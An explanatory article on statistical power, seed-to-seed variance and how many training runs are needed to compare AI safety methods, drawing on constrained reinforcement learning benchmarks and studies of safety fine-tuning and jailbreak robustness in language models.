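# Statistical power and paired designs in small comparisons of AI safety methods

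## What a comparison of two safety methods measures

AI safety researchers often compare two training methods by training some AI systems with each and testing which systems behave more safely. Training takes a great deal of computing time, so most of these experiments are small. Five or fewer training runs per method are common, and *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers usually run such an experiment on language models just once. The statistical question is how much such a small experiment can establish.

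Training is partly random, so the result of comparing two safety methods depends partly on chance. Training software draws random numbers to set a neural network's starting weights, shuffle the data and pick exploratory actions. A *seed* is the number that starts the random number generator, and a new seed changes all of these draws. A *run* is one complete training, and an *arm* is all the runs of one method. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce different systems, and one may be much safer than the other.

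### Two kinds of experiment

In reinforcement learning, a policy (a rule, nowadays usually a neural network, that picks an action in each situation) learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which rises when the policy does something unsafe such as hitting an obstacle. Training then looks for the policy that solves

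maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ cost limit

where rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, E is the average over everything random in the environment and the policy, and γ is a discount factor just below 1 that gives later steps less weight.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) introduces eight simulated robot tasks of this kind. In one, a rolling sphere drives to a series of goals across a floor scattered with hazards. It incurs cost for touching solid hazards or entering soft ones, and the cost of entering a soft hazard rises the deeper it goes. In another, a walking robot incurs cost at every step above a speed limit. A policy trained with a standard algorithm that ignores cost drove straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals in one plotted episode. A policy from a constrained method, which switches to reducing cost whenever the estimated cost exceeds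 the allowed limit, went around most of the hazards and reached 31 goals.

An *episode* is one test trial of a trained policy, from its starting state to its end. Each episode has its own evaluation seed, which determines details such as where the hazards are. A training seed controls the run that produced the policy. Tomilin and colleagues trained each method with ten seeds per task, averaged each final policy's cost over 128 episodes, and called a policy safe if the average stayed below 25. Because the limit applies to the average, a policy with a mean cost of 20 can still exceed 25 in many episodes. For some purposes, the share of episodes over the limit is more useful.

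Safety fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model, meant to make it decline harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. An episode here is one prompt and the model's answer to it. A second language model, called the judge, usually scores the answer. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave each model 288 harmful requests and had a judge label every answer as refusal, deflection, compliance or incoherent text. They used the share of compliant answers as the measure of the model's harmful compliance. They were studying how ordinary fine-tuning weakens safety, but the same measure can be used for methods meant to strengthen it.

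A comparison of safety methods should test harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score and be useless. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the adversarial prompts that most often succeeded against it. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11.5% to 2.1%, but refusals of harmless prompts that resembled attacks rose from 22.4% to 83.8%. Researchers therefore tend to report both the attack success rate on harmful prompts and the refusal rate on harmless ones, as *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) does.

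### A claim about a model and a claim about a method

A result from either kind of experiment can support two different claims. The first is that one trained model is safer than another. This claim is about two saved checkpoints, and we can measure the difference between them as precisely as we like by running more test episodes. The second is that one training method produces safer models than another. This claim is about every model the methods could produce, including those nobody has trained.

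Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, draw this line between an *artifact* and the *procedure* that created it. Their subject was BERT, a language model that thousands of papers had studied, mostly through a few published checkpoints. To find out which findings belonged to the procedure, they trained it 25 times with different seeds. Write L(s) for the true score of the model that seed s produces. A claim about a checkpoint is a claim about one value of L. A claim about the method is, in their formulation, a claim about the average over all seeds,

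θ = E[L(S)]

and the natural estimate of θ is the mean score of the runs in hand. Each run contributes one draw of L(S), however many episodes went into scoring it. For a claim about a method, then, the unit of evidence is the run.

In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with a biologist who wants to know how well a subspecies of rat learns mazes. The biologist does not send one rat through the maze a thousand times, because that rat may be unusually fit or lazy. Patterson and colleagues also warn that an average may not describe any individual. When they trained 1,000 agents with one algorithm on a simple driving task, the mean return was about −425, but most agents scored near −450 and a minority near −250. Someone who will deploy a single policy may care more about that spread than about θ.

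Runs with fixed settings test a method only at those settings, however many seeds are used, so a claim about the method in general goes beyond what they measured. On one task, Tomilin and colleagues lowered a single setting, which limits how far the policy may change in one update, from 0.3 to 0.1. The rewards of three methods rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, and all three overtook a method that had been ahead of them.

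A company choosing between two finished models for release needs only the claim about checkpoints. A researcher recommending a method needs the claim about the method, and published evidence for that often consists of one checkpoint per arm. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's safe-completion training, which rewards answers that are both safe and helpful, improves on training a model to comply or refuse. Its controlled comparison trains one model each way, holds everything else constant, and grades four answers from each model to about 9,000 prompts. The roughly 36,000 graded answers per model measure the behaviour of those two models very precisely, but the error bars cannot include variation between training runs, because each arm has only one. Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than a full point on a four-point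 scale, which is unlikely to be due to seed variation alone. Seed variation could more easily explain the gap in the human reviewers' safety scores, 0.90 against 0.87. A second pair of models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, differed in the same direction, though those two also differ in architecture and training data.

Gupta and colleagues compare training on the hardest half of a pool of attack prompts with training on a random half, mixing harmless prompts into both. Attacks succeeded 5.1% of the time after training on the hardest half and 7.9% after training on the random half. The paper lists a single training seed. A smaller Llama model gave nearly the same gap, 3.4% against 6.8%. This repetition helps, but it still leaves only two pairs of runs.

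Fraser and colleagues gave one fine-tuned model the same 440 unsafe prompts five times to see how much its score varied, and separately fine-tuned five models that differed only in seed. Repeating the test measures *within-run variance*, the variation in one model's results from episode to episode. Repeating the training adds *between-run variance*, the variation in true scores among models produced by the same method. A very small test cannot separate the two kinds of variance. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals* (2026), two training runs with the same configuration gave refusal rates of 20% and 40%, but the test had ten prompts, so the results differed by two answers.

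### An invented example

In this example with invented numbers, method A's policies violate a safety limit in 30% of episodes on average, and method B's in 20%. For both methods, the true violation rate has a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 10 percentage points across runs. The arithmetic is the same whether the policies control simulated robots that exceed a limit on safety penalties or are language models that comply with harmful prompts.

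A 10-point spread is fairly wide. It implies that three runs of one method will usually span about 17 points from best to worst, whereas Cao and colleagues found a median span of 5 points and a maximum of 26. The calculations below also assume that true rates follow a bell curve. This can be only approximately true, because such a curve would give about 2% of B's runs a negative violation rate.

B is the better method here by a wide margin, but if a researcher trains one policy with each method, there is about a 24% chance that A's policy will be safer. Suppose A's policy has a true rate of 22% and B's has 27%, and 1,000 test episodes of each reproduce those rates. A statistical test will then correctly find that A's policy is significantly safer. The researcher would be wrong to conclude from this that A is the better method, and running another 100,000 episodes with the same two policies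 would only make the researcher more confident in that mistake.

The *standardised effect* is the difference between the two methods' means divided by the standard deviation across runs: (30 − 20)/10 = 1. It expresses the difference relative to the variation between seeds. If the standard deviation across runs had been 20 points, the same 10-point improvement would be an effect of 0.5 and much harder to detect. The divisor has to be the standard deviation across runs. Single episodes either violate the limit or do not, and the standard deviation across them is about 43 points in this example. Dividing by that gives 0.23, which does not measure how reliably one method beats the other.

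### The vocabulary of a statistical test

A test starts from a *null hypothesis*, usually that methods A and B have the same average θ. The *p-value* is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

Suppose a group trains five runs with each method and tests every policy so thoroughly that its violation rate is known almost exactly. Suppose also that the sample averages of 30% and 20%, and the standard deviations of 10 points, happen to match the true values. The standard error of the difference, its typical distance from the true value, is 10 × √(2/5), or 6.3 points, so the difference is 1.58 standard errors from zero. A t-test, which uses that ratio and allows for the small number of runs, gives a p-value of 0.15. If A and B were equally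 safe, about one experiment in seven would show a gap at least this large in either direction. The difference is therefore not statistically significant, even though the group's estimate of it is exactly right.

A *false positive* is a significant result when there is no true difference. At the 0.05 threshold, a test whose assumptions hold gives a false positive in 5% of comparisons between equal methods. Seven equally good methods make 21 pairs, so a researcher who tests every pair should expect about one false positive. Judging by eye does not prevent this kind of mistake. *How Many Random Seeds* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) plots the performance of two reinforcement learning algorithms on a simulated running task, with five seeds each. One looks clearly better, and the 95% confidence intervals barely seem to overlap, but the two algorithms perform equally well.

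A *false negative* is a failure to detect a difference that exists, and *statistical power* is the probability of detecting it. With five runs per arm and a true standardised effect of 1, a two-sided t-test at the 0.05 threshold has about 29% power. About seven in ten groups comparing A and B with this many runs would therefore miss a real ten-point improvement. Power always refers to a difference of a stated size, and the same test on ten runs would detect a standardised effect of 3 nearly every time.

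The most common misreading of a p-value is that it gives the probability that the null hypothesis is true. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found this and related errors even among people with advanced statistical training. Colas and colleagues come close to it in one sentence, which describes significance as a small chance that the true difference is zero. A p-value can differ greatly from the probability that the null hypothesis is true. In a hypothetical set of 200 comparisons with five runs per arm, the methods are equal in 100 and the true effect is 1 in the other 100. Tests at the 0.05 threshold would flag about 5 of the first hundred and 29 of the second as significant. About 15% of the significant results would therefore be false, three times the 5% that the misreading would suggest.

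A *confidence interval* is a range computed from the data. If the experiment were repeated many times, a stated share of these ranges, usually 95%, would contain the true value. For the mean of one arm, the interval is the sample mean ± t × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation across the n runs and t is a multiplier that is larger when there are fewer runs. Patterson and colleagues give t as 4.303 for three runs and 2.262 for ten. If A's runs average 30% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval is 5% to 55% with three runs and 23% to 37% with ten.

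An interval for the difference between two methods is more informative than a result of "not significant" alone. For the group whose five runs per arm matched the truth, the interval runs from B being about 5 points worse than A to B being about 25 points better. Their experiment therefore has not shown that the methods are equally safe.

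## How much results change from one random seed to the next

The power of a comparison depends on how much runs of the same method differ, and the example above assumed a standard deviation of 10 points. Measuring the actual standard deviation requires training one method many times, changing only the seed. Researchers have done this for simulated robots, Atari games and language models, and the differences between seeds are often as large as the improvements that papers report.

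### Early demonstrations in reinforcement learning

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained one algorithm, TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), ten times on HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. Only the random seed differed between runs. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group's learning curve. The two averages looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test, averaged over the whole course of training, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and about six of them should look significant at the 0.05 threshold by chance. This one split therefore shows that seeds alone can produce such a difference, but not how often they do.

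Colas and colleagues got a similar result on the same task. The two algorithms in the plot described earlier were both DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), run from the same public code with five seeds each. Welch's t-test, which allows the two arms to have different variances, gave p = 0.031. A *bootstrap* interval for the difference, computed by repeatedly resampling the observed runs, ran from 259 to 1,564 points of return. Both results were false positives, since the two arms used the same algorithm and code. Further checks suggested that with five seeds such false positives happen somewhat more often than the nominal 5%.

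These examples each used one task, but Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, examined a whole benchmark, Atari 100k, which gives an algorithm only two to three hours of play in each of 26 games. Most published results on it came from three or five runs. Agarwal and colleagues trained five published algorithms 100 times each on all 26 games. They then repeatedly sampled a few runs from each set of 100 to see what a group with only that many runs would have reported.

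Papers usually summarize results on this benchmark by the median score across games, and several published medians were far too high or too low. They probably ranked two of the algorithms, DER and OTR, in the wrong order. To find out how many runs it takes to establish a real improvement, Agarwal and colleagues compared an algorithm with a copy whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. They needed 25 runs to establish a 25% improvement in the median and 100 runs to establish a 10% improvement.

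The intervals are wide partly because the median depends on only the one or two games in the middle. When Agarwal and colleagues instead averaged the middle half of all the scores, the same runs gave much narrower intervals. Some published gaps also came from differences in scoring. A few papers had reported the best score reached during training, which can be inflated by lucky fluctuations, while others reported the final score. When DER was scored by its best result during training, it scored far above the published result of CURL, an algorithm that had seemed to beat it.

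### Safe reinforcement learning

The most direct evidence on constrained reinforcement learning comes from CRAX, whose simulator is fast enough to run many seeds. Tomilin and colleagues trained eight methods, seven of which take cost into account, with 20 seeds each on the easiest version of all eight tasks. For each method, they computed a 95% confidence interval around the mean final score and expressed half its width as a percentage of that mean. This half-width, averaged over methods, tasks, and both reward and cost, was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five.

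With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% on two of the tasks in which a sphere rolls around an arena and about 30% on three harder tasks. On the hardest tasks, it was still about 30% with 20 seeds because a run occasionally failed to learn a useful policy.

Tomilin and colleagues conclude that seeds beyond the fifth add little on most tasks. However, much of the early narrowing of the confidence interval comes from the formula for its half-width, t × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation across n seeds. The multiplier t is large for two or three seeds, because so few runs give a poor estimate of s, and it falls steeply as the next few are added.

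| Seeds | t | Half-width in standard deviations (t/√n) | Half-width measured on CRAX, % of mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 8.98 | about 90 |
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 | 40 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 | 22 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.47 | about 30 on the hardest tasks |

If the standard deviation s stayed the same, the interval would be half as wide with five seeds as with three, falling from 40% to 20%. The measured 22% is close to that. The same drop would occur for any method, however much its results varied between runs.

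The same table allows a rough estimate of the standard deviation needed for a power calculation. If these are standard t-intervals, a half-width of 22% with five seeds implies a standard deviation across runs of about 18% of the mean. On the hardest tasks, a half-width of 30% with 20 seeds implies a standard deviation of about 64% of the mean. Both figures mix reward with cost, and variation expressed as a percentage of the mean can become very large for a safe policy whose mean cost is close to zero.

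An interval around one method's mean also does not show whether an experiment can tell two methods apart. Suppose two methods both have a standard deviation of 18% of the mean, and a researcher trains each five times. The difference between their averages has a standard error of 18 × √(2/5), or about 11%, and is significant in a t-test only if it exceeds 2.31 standard errors, or about 26%. If the true difference were 26%, the test would detect it only about half the time. More seeds still help considerably. For a standardised effect of 1, increasing the runs per method from five to ten raises the power from 29% to 56%.

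On two CRAX tasks, one with a robot arm and one in which the sphere pushes a block, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20. The first three runs happened to agree, and a researcher who had only those runs could not have known that the later ones would not. Samples this small often underestimate the spread. When scores follow a bell curve, the standard deviation from three runs is less than half the true one in 22% of experiments. The underestimate must be much larger to make the three-seed interval narrower than the 20-seed one, and with a bell curve that would happen only about 3% of the time for any one method. A more likely explanation is that most runs succeed and a few fail badly, so three runs often include no failures.

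Such lopsided results are common. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC, with 100 seeds on each of 59 simulated control tasks. Only about 32% of the resulting sets of scores were compatible with a normal distribution. Many of the rest may have been close to normal, since a test on 100 runs also detects mild departures, but some were heavily skewed and others had two separate peaks. On a task in which the policy must swing a pendulum upright, 30% of PPO runs failed, and their scores were more than one standard deviation from the mean. At that failure rate, three runs will all succeed 34% of the time, and five runs 17% of the time.

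Tanaka and Mahmood also measured the gap between runs at the 5th and 95th percentiles, as a share of the range of possible scores. Near the end of training, on tasks that all the algorithms could learn to some degree, the gap averaged 33% for PPO and 25% for SAC, and was 11% for TD-MPC, which learns a model of its environment and plans with it. In their supervised-learning experiments, such as image classification, the gap never exceeded 5%. Most of the methods in CRAX build on PPO, which had the widest spread of these algorithms.

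Changing a method can alter the spread of results across seeds as well as their average. When Tanaka and Mahmood added normalisation layers to the networks, the gap between PPO runs narrowed, while the gap between SAC runs mostly stayed the same or grew. The two arms of a comparison may therefore have quite different standard deviations, and a standard deviation measured on an established baseline may be wrong for the new method.

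### Language models

Researchers have seldom repeated safety fine-tuning with many seeds, so part of the evidence comes from related kinds of training. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on two sets of harmless instructions, using five seeds for each combination. The harmfulness score was the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, a Llama model trained for four passes through the data scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. This gap of 0.09 is wider than the typical span Cao and colleagues found, but far below their maximum.

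Some of that nine-point gap came from randomness in the test. Fraser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 0.7, so the same model would have scored slightly differently if tested again. On 440 prompts, this randomness adds a standard deviation of at most 2 points, which is probably too small to explain the whole gap.

Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, so this variation did not change the experiment's main result. A smaller result about temperature was less reliable. On average, the Llama models were more harmful at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with only one fine-tuned model could have found the opposite.

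Seeds can matter as much for larger models. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. They used LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the original weights and training only small matrices added to them. Three runs that differed only in their seeds scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a reasoning benchmark. This 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any change they had tested to the data or training recipe, so they discarded five conclusions they had already written down.

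This experiment measured accuracy, not safety, and three runs give a very imprecise estimate of the spread. The estimated standard deviation is 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. An effect can also be real even if it is smaller than the range between seeds. One recipe change made a difference of 6.9 points, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos kept that conclusion because it held across 15 separately trained models.

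The effect of the seed also depended on the measure. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words. But the share of answers that lacked the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%, and the model with 41% also had the low score. In safety work, the standard deviation of attack success may therefore be no guide to the standard deviation of refusals on harmless prompts.

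*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) provides more detailed evidence on safety training itself. A jailbreak is a prompt that disguises a harmful request to get past a model's safety training. Chang and colleagues started with 25 collections of pretraining text and, for each, three 1-billion-parameter base models that differed only in their pretraining seed. They gave each base model the same safety training in two separate runs, with seeds that changed only the order of the examples. They then collected 20 answers to each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts from each of the 150 resulting models, and used an automatic judge to identify refusals.

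The choice of pretraining text accounted for 49% of the variance in how often models failed to refuse, the base model for 32%, and the seed of the safety training for the remaining 19%. These shares are rough, and the 95% interval for the safety training seed's share runs from 11% to 37%. A single model's rate was typically 3.4 points away from the average over many models trained on the same collection of text, while the averages for different collections had a standard deviation of only 3.5 points. As a result, comparing two collections with one model each gave the wrong order 23% of the time, judged against the average of all six models from each collection. With three base models per collection, the typical error fell to 2.0 points.

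These figures imply that a new seed for the safety training changes a model's overall rate by about 2 points, and a new base model changes it by nearly 3. These estimates apply to small models that all received the same kind of safety training. The judge also missed many refusals, so its average non-refusal rate of 53% fell to 28% after a check against human labels.

Models with similar averages can also differ in which prompts succeed. Chang and colleagues computed each model's non-refusal rate on every prompt and correlated these rates between pairs of models. The average correlation was 0.98 for models that shared a base model. It was 0.81 for models from different pretraining runs on the same text, barely higher than the 0.78 for models trained on different text. The attack that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in 67% of pairs that shared a base model, but in only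 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs. Weaknesses found in one model are therefore an unreliable guide to those of the next model that the same procedure produces.

### Where the variation comes from

The seed controls the initial weights, which set where training starts, and the data order, which determines which examples shape the early updates. In reinforcement learning, it also controls exploratory actions and random details of the training environment. Their effects can compound because a policy learns from data that its own actions produce. A run that finds a reward early will collect more experience near it, while another run may never find it. This feedback may explain why Tanaka and Mahmood saw so much more variation in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning.

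Some variation remains even when the seed is the same. Graphics processors add up many numbers in parallel, in an order that can change from one run to the next, and the rounding error depends on the order. These differences can grow over a long training run. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of their base models twice more with its original seed, so that the initial weights and the data order were identical. After safety training, models built on the three versions had an average correlation of 0.84 across prompts, compared with 0.81 for models with different pretraining seeds and 0.98 for models that share a base model. This result may not carry over to fine-tuning, which takes far fewer steps and so gives rounding differences less time to grow.

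Publishing the seed, or agreeing on a standard one, does not solve the problem either. Agarwal and colleagues point out that results from a fixed seed don't show how an algorithm would perform with other seeds, and that the seed may happen to favour one algorithm over another.

For supervised learning, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured the variance from each source of randomness on five tasks, including image classification, language understanding and predicting how peptides bind to an immune protein. For each source, they trained 200 times, varying that source and holding the others fixed. The random split of examples into training and test sets produced the most variance. The initial weights generally produced less than half as much, about the same as the order of the data and the search for good training settings,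 which also involves chance.

Many researchers vary only the initial weights and treat the result as the variation of the method. This leaves out most of the randomness, and extra runs cannot make up for it, because every run shares the same luck in everything else. Let σ² be the variance of a single run's score when all the sources are random, and let f be the share of that variance that comes from the sources a researcher holds fixed. The average of k runs then has variance

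σ² × [f + (1 − f)/k]

More runs shrink only the second term. However large k becomes, the variance stays above fσ², which is the variance of an average over 1/f fully randomised runs. If half the variance comes from fixed sources, an average over a thousand runs is no more precise than one over two fully randomised runs. The runs differ only in what the researcher varied, so their spread doesn't reveal the variance from fixed sources, and error bars computed from it are too small.

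Bouthillier and colleagues found that, even on the task where varying only the initial weights worked best, averaging up to 100 such runs was no more precise than averaging two fully randomised ones. When they varied everything except the search for training settings, the average was as precise as that of 2 to 100 fully randomised runs, depending on the task, and took the same amount of compute as varying the initial weights alone.

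Researchers who study safety fine-tuning hold the base model fixed more often than any other source of variation. Among the models that Chang and colleagues trained on the same text, the base model accounted for 32 of the 51 percentage points of variance that the text did not explain, so f is about 0.63. Repeating the safety training on one base model any number of times would therefore give no more information about the average for that text than training 1.6 independently pretrained models. A researcher can ignore this source of variation if the claim is about a single base model, such as one release of Llama. Testing a claim about how a safety method affects language models in general requires several base models as well as several seeds.

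## How many independent training runs a claim needs

The number of runs a comparison needs depends on the difference worth detecting, the standard deviation across runs, and the error rates the researcher will accept. The simplest case is an unpaired comparison, in which every run has its own seed.

### The formula

If each method gets n runs, and scores have a standard deviation of σ across runs for both methods, each method's mean score has variance σ²/n. The difference between the two means has variance 2σ²/n, so its standard error is σ√(2/n).

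A two-sided test at the 0.05 threshold calls the difference significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference is Δ, the observed differences scatter around Δ, and 80% of them fall above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. For 80% power, that point must be no lower than the significance threshold, so Δ must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. In general,

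Δ = (z_α/2 + z_β) × σ√(2/n)

where α is the false positive rate, β is the accepted chance of missing the difference, and the two z values are the distances 1.96 and 0.84. Solving for n gives the number of runs per arm:

n = 2(z_α/2 + z_β)² σ²/Δ²

Twice the square of 2.80 is 15.7, so n is about 16/(Δ/σ)², where Δ/σ is the standardised effect. Halving the effect quadruples the number of runs needed. For 90% power, the 16 rises to 21.

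In the running example, where method B cuts violations from 30% to 20% and the standardised effect is 1, the formula gives 16 runs per arm. The formula assumes σ is known, but a t-test uses an estimate of σ from the runs, which raises the number to 17 per arm. The experiment therefore needs 34 training runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a method that removes a third of violations.

If the two arms have different standard deviations, σ_A² + σ_B² replaces 2σ² in the formula. A researcher can save runs by reusing a baseline that someone else has already run many times with the same code. In the example, 20 existing runs of method A would reduce the new runs of B needed to about 13, but B would need at least 8 however many baseline runs existed.

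In the previous section's data from CRAX, the robot-safety benchmark, the standard deviation across runs was roughly 18% of a method's mean score. With that much variation, detecting a 10% reduction in cost would take about 50 runs per arm. On the hardest tasks, where the standard deviation was about 64% of the mean, detecting even a 50% reduction would take about 26 runs per arm.

The number of training runs needed to support a claim about language models depends on how broad the claim is. Gupta and colleagues listed one seed and found a 2.8-point gap in attack success between two ways of choosing training prompts. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, changing the seed for the safety training moved a model's refusal rate by about 2 points. If the same spread applied to Gupta and colleagues' models, establishing a true gap of 2.8 points would take about nine runs per arm. A claim that covers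 other base models has to allow for variation between them too. Chang and colleagues measured a 3.4-point spread when the base model also changed, which would raise the number to about 24 runs per arm.

### What 3, 5, 10 and 20 runs can detect

Most researchers have a fixed budget, so it is often more useful to ask what difference a given number of runs can detect. The second and third columns of the table below give the smallest effect that an ordinary t-test detects with 80% power. The other columns come from simulations in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* by Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019). They drew scores for two imaginary algorithms from normal distributions a known distance apart, applied Welch's t-test, and repeated this 10,000 times for each combination of effect size and number of seeds.

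| Runs per arm | Smallest effect with 80% power | Same, in the running example | Simulated power, effect 0.5 | Simulated power, effect 1 | Simulated power, effect 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.07 | 31 points | 5% | 12% | 37% |
| 5 | 2.02 | 20 points | 9% | 27% | 77% |
| 10 | 1.32 | 13 points | 19% | 55% | 99% |
| 20 | 0.91 | 9 points | 34% | 86% | not simulated |

With three runs per arm, the smallest reliably detectable improvement in the running example is 31 points, which is more than A's entire violation rate. For an effect of 0.5, three runs per arm give a significant result 5% of the time, which is no higher than the false positive rate allowed by a 0.05 threshold.

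The shape of the score distribution changed these figures only modestly. With five seeds and an effect of 1, Welch's test had 27% power when the scores followed a bell curve, 23% when they formed two separate peaks, and 40% when they were strongly skewed. With 20 seeds, all three figures were between 86% and 87%.

Colas and colleagues recommend about 100 seeds per arm for an effect of 0.5, 20 for an effect of 1, and 5 to 10 for an effect of 2. The calculation gives 64, 17 and 6. Their figure for 0.5 is so much higher because they simulated 50 seeds, which gave 69% power, and 100, which gave 94%, but nothing in between. A researcher who followed that advice exactly would train 72 more models than necessary across the two arms.

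They also recommend lowering the significance threshold to 0.01 when the scores may not follow a bell curve, because Welch's test produces too many false positives on such scores. The stricter threshold raises the 16 in the formula to 23.

To try this with real algorithms, they trained SAC and TD3, two standard reinforcement learning methods, 192 times each on HalfCheetah, the simulated running task. SAC was better by 0.93 standard deviations, a large difference for this field. They then drew small samples from each algorithm's 192 runs to see how often a test would detect the difference.

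They conclude that tests of means need 10 to 15 seeds, but this is probably too low. The formula gives about 18, and using the t-distribution raises that to 20. In their table of results, the figures for the two t-tests also seem to be under the headings of the two rank tests, and vice versa. The column labelled "t-test" shows zero power with three seeds. That is impossible for a t-test on such data, but the Mann-Whitney test would always show it, because it uses only the ranking of the scores and cannot give a p-value below 0.05 with three runs per arm. If the headings are swapped, Welch's test had 30% power with five seeds, 78% with 15 and 84% with 20, so a group with five seeds per algorithm would usually have missed the difference.

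### A variance budget for language models

Verma (2026) applies the same formula to language models trained on automatically checked rewards, such as whether a maths answer is correct, and calls the result a variance budget in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between seeds, detecting a 5-point gain takes about 16 seeds per arm, a 3-point gain about 44 and a 2-point gain about 99. Few groups train close to 99 models per method, so Verma concludes that most published gains of about 2 points, including most of those in the book, lack enough evidence.

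These numbers depend heavily on the 5-point standard deviation, and Verma does not say which runs it came from. It is close to the 4.4 points that Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three Greek-reasoning runs imply, but more than twice the 2 points from changing the safety-training seed in Chang and colleagues' data. With a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a 5-point gain would take only four runs per arm. Each group therefore has to use its own standard deviation to calculate how many runs it needs.

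The σ must also measure how much the score would change if someone trained the model again. Verma warns against three substitutes that are easier to obtain: the fluctuation of one run's score between checkpoints, the uncertainty from a limited number of test questions, and the variation between prompts. One caption in the book mistakenly describes a 5-point gain as defensible with three seeds. With a standard deviation of 5 points, three seeds per arm would detect that gain about one time in six.

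The alternative to adding runs is reducing σ, since the number of runs needed is proportional to σ². In one of Verma's comparisons, a model with its weights compressed to 4 bits varied about a third as much between seeds as the uncompressed version, which cut the required seeds from 56 to about 7. This reduction is only as reliable as the two estimates of σ it depends on. With three runs per setup, two setups with identical true spread would show a difference this large in a given direction one time in ten.

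### A case where three seeds were enough

Some safety methods differ so much that a small experiment can tell them apart. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains two language models against each other. An attacker rewrites harmful requests to get them past a defender, and the defender learns to refuse them. The paper compares this method with MAGIC, an earlier method of the same kind, using three seeds per method on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. One of the MAGIC runs was the originally published one, and Yu, Wen and colleagues trained the other two.

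On a set of disguised harmful requests, attacks succeeded against the three MAGIC models 19.8%, 21.2% and 18.1% of the time, and against the three DACE models 6.8%, 6.2% and 7.6% of the time. The means differ by 12.8 points, and the standard deviations are 1.55 and 0.70. The standardised effect is nearly 11, far above 3.07, the smallest effect that can be reliably detected with three runs per method. It would still exceed 3.07 if the true standard deviation were three times the estimate.

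Yu and colleagues describe their main safety margins as 10 to 100 times the seed spread. But they propose measuring that spread by the larger of the two standard deviations, and the margins are about 3 to 10 times that figure, which is still enough for the biggest ones.

Three seeds per method were too few to tell whether the methods differ in general usefulness. Compliance with harmless requests differed by 0.03 points and instruction-following by 0.11, both well within the spread across seeds, and Yu and colleagues treat these differences as noise. With that spread, three runs per method could reliably detect a difference in compliance of about 1.2 points. Detecting a difference of 0.03 points, which would hardly matter, would take more than 2,000 runs per method.

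To find out which parts of DACE matter, Yu and colleagues trained partial versions once each and divided the improvement over MAGIC among three additions. They attribute 2.0 points to replaying old attacks, 2.8 to a grid of attack strategies, and 8.2 to rewarding the attacker for covering that grid. Given the spread across the three seeds, two single runs of equally good methods would typically differ by about 1.7 points. The 8.2-point gain is much larger than that, but the two smaller gains could easily be luck.

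The 12.8-point difference is also in doubt because the model that judged the answers had provided the reward during training, and more seeds would not resolve this. When GPT-4o judged one model from each method instead, attacks succeeded 25.7% of the time against DACE and 26.2% against MAGIC, a gap of half a point. With a third judge, WildGuard, the gap was 21 points. The seed analysis shows that the two methods differ on one judge's measure of harm, but the size of the difference depends on the judge.

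### Planning from a small pilot

A researcher who doesn't know σ can estimate it from a few preliminary runs, but the estimate is often badly wrong. Colas and colleagues' 2018 paper on random seeds gives an example with a true effect of 0.9 standard deviations. A five-run pilot can easily underestimate the standard deviation by 40%, which would lead the researcher to plan 7 runs per arm when 17 are necessary.

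Those figures are for a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in one direction only. A two-sided test needs 21 runs. With 7, it would have about 34% power, although the researcher would believe it had 80%. This error is not rare, because if scores follow a bell curve, about one five-run pilot in six underestimates the standard deviation by at least 40%.

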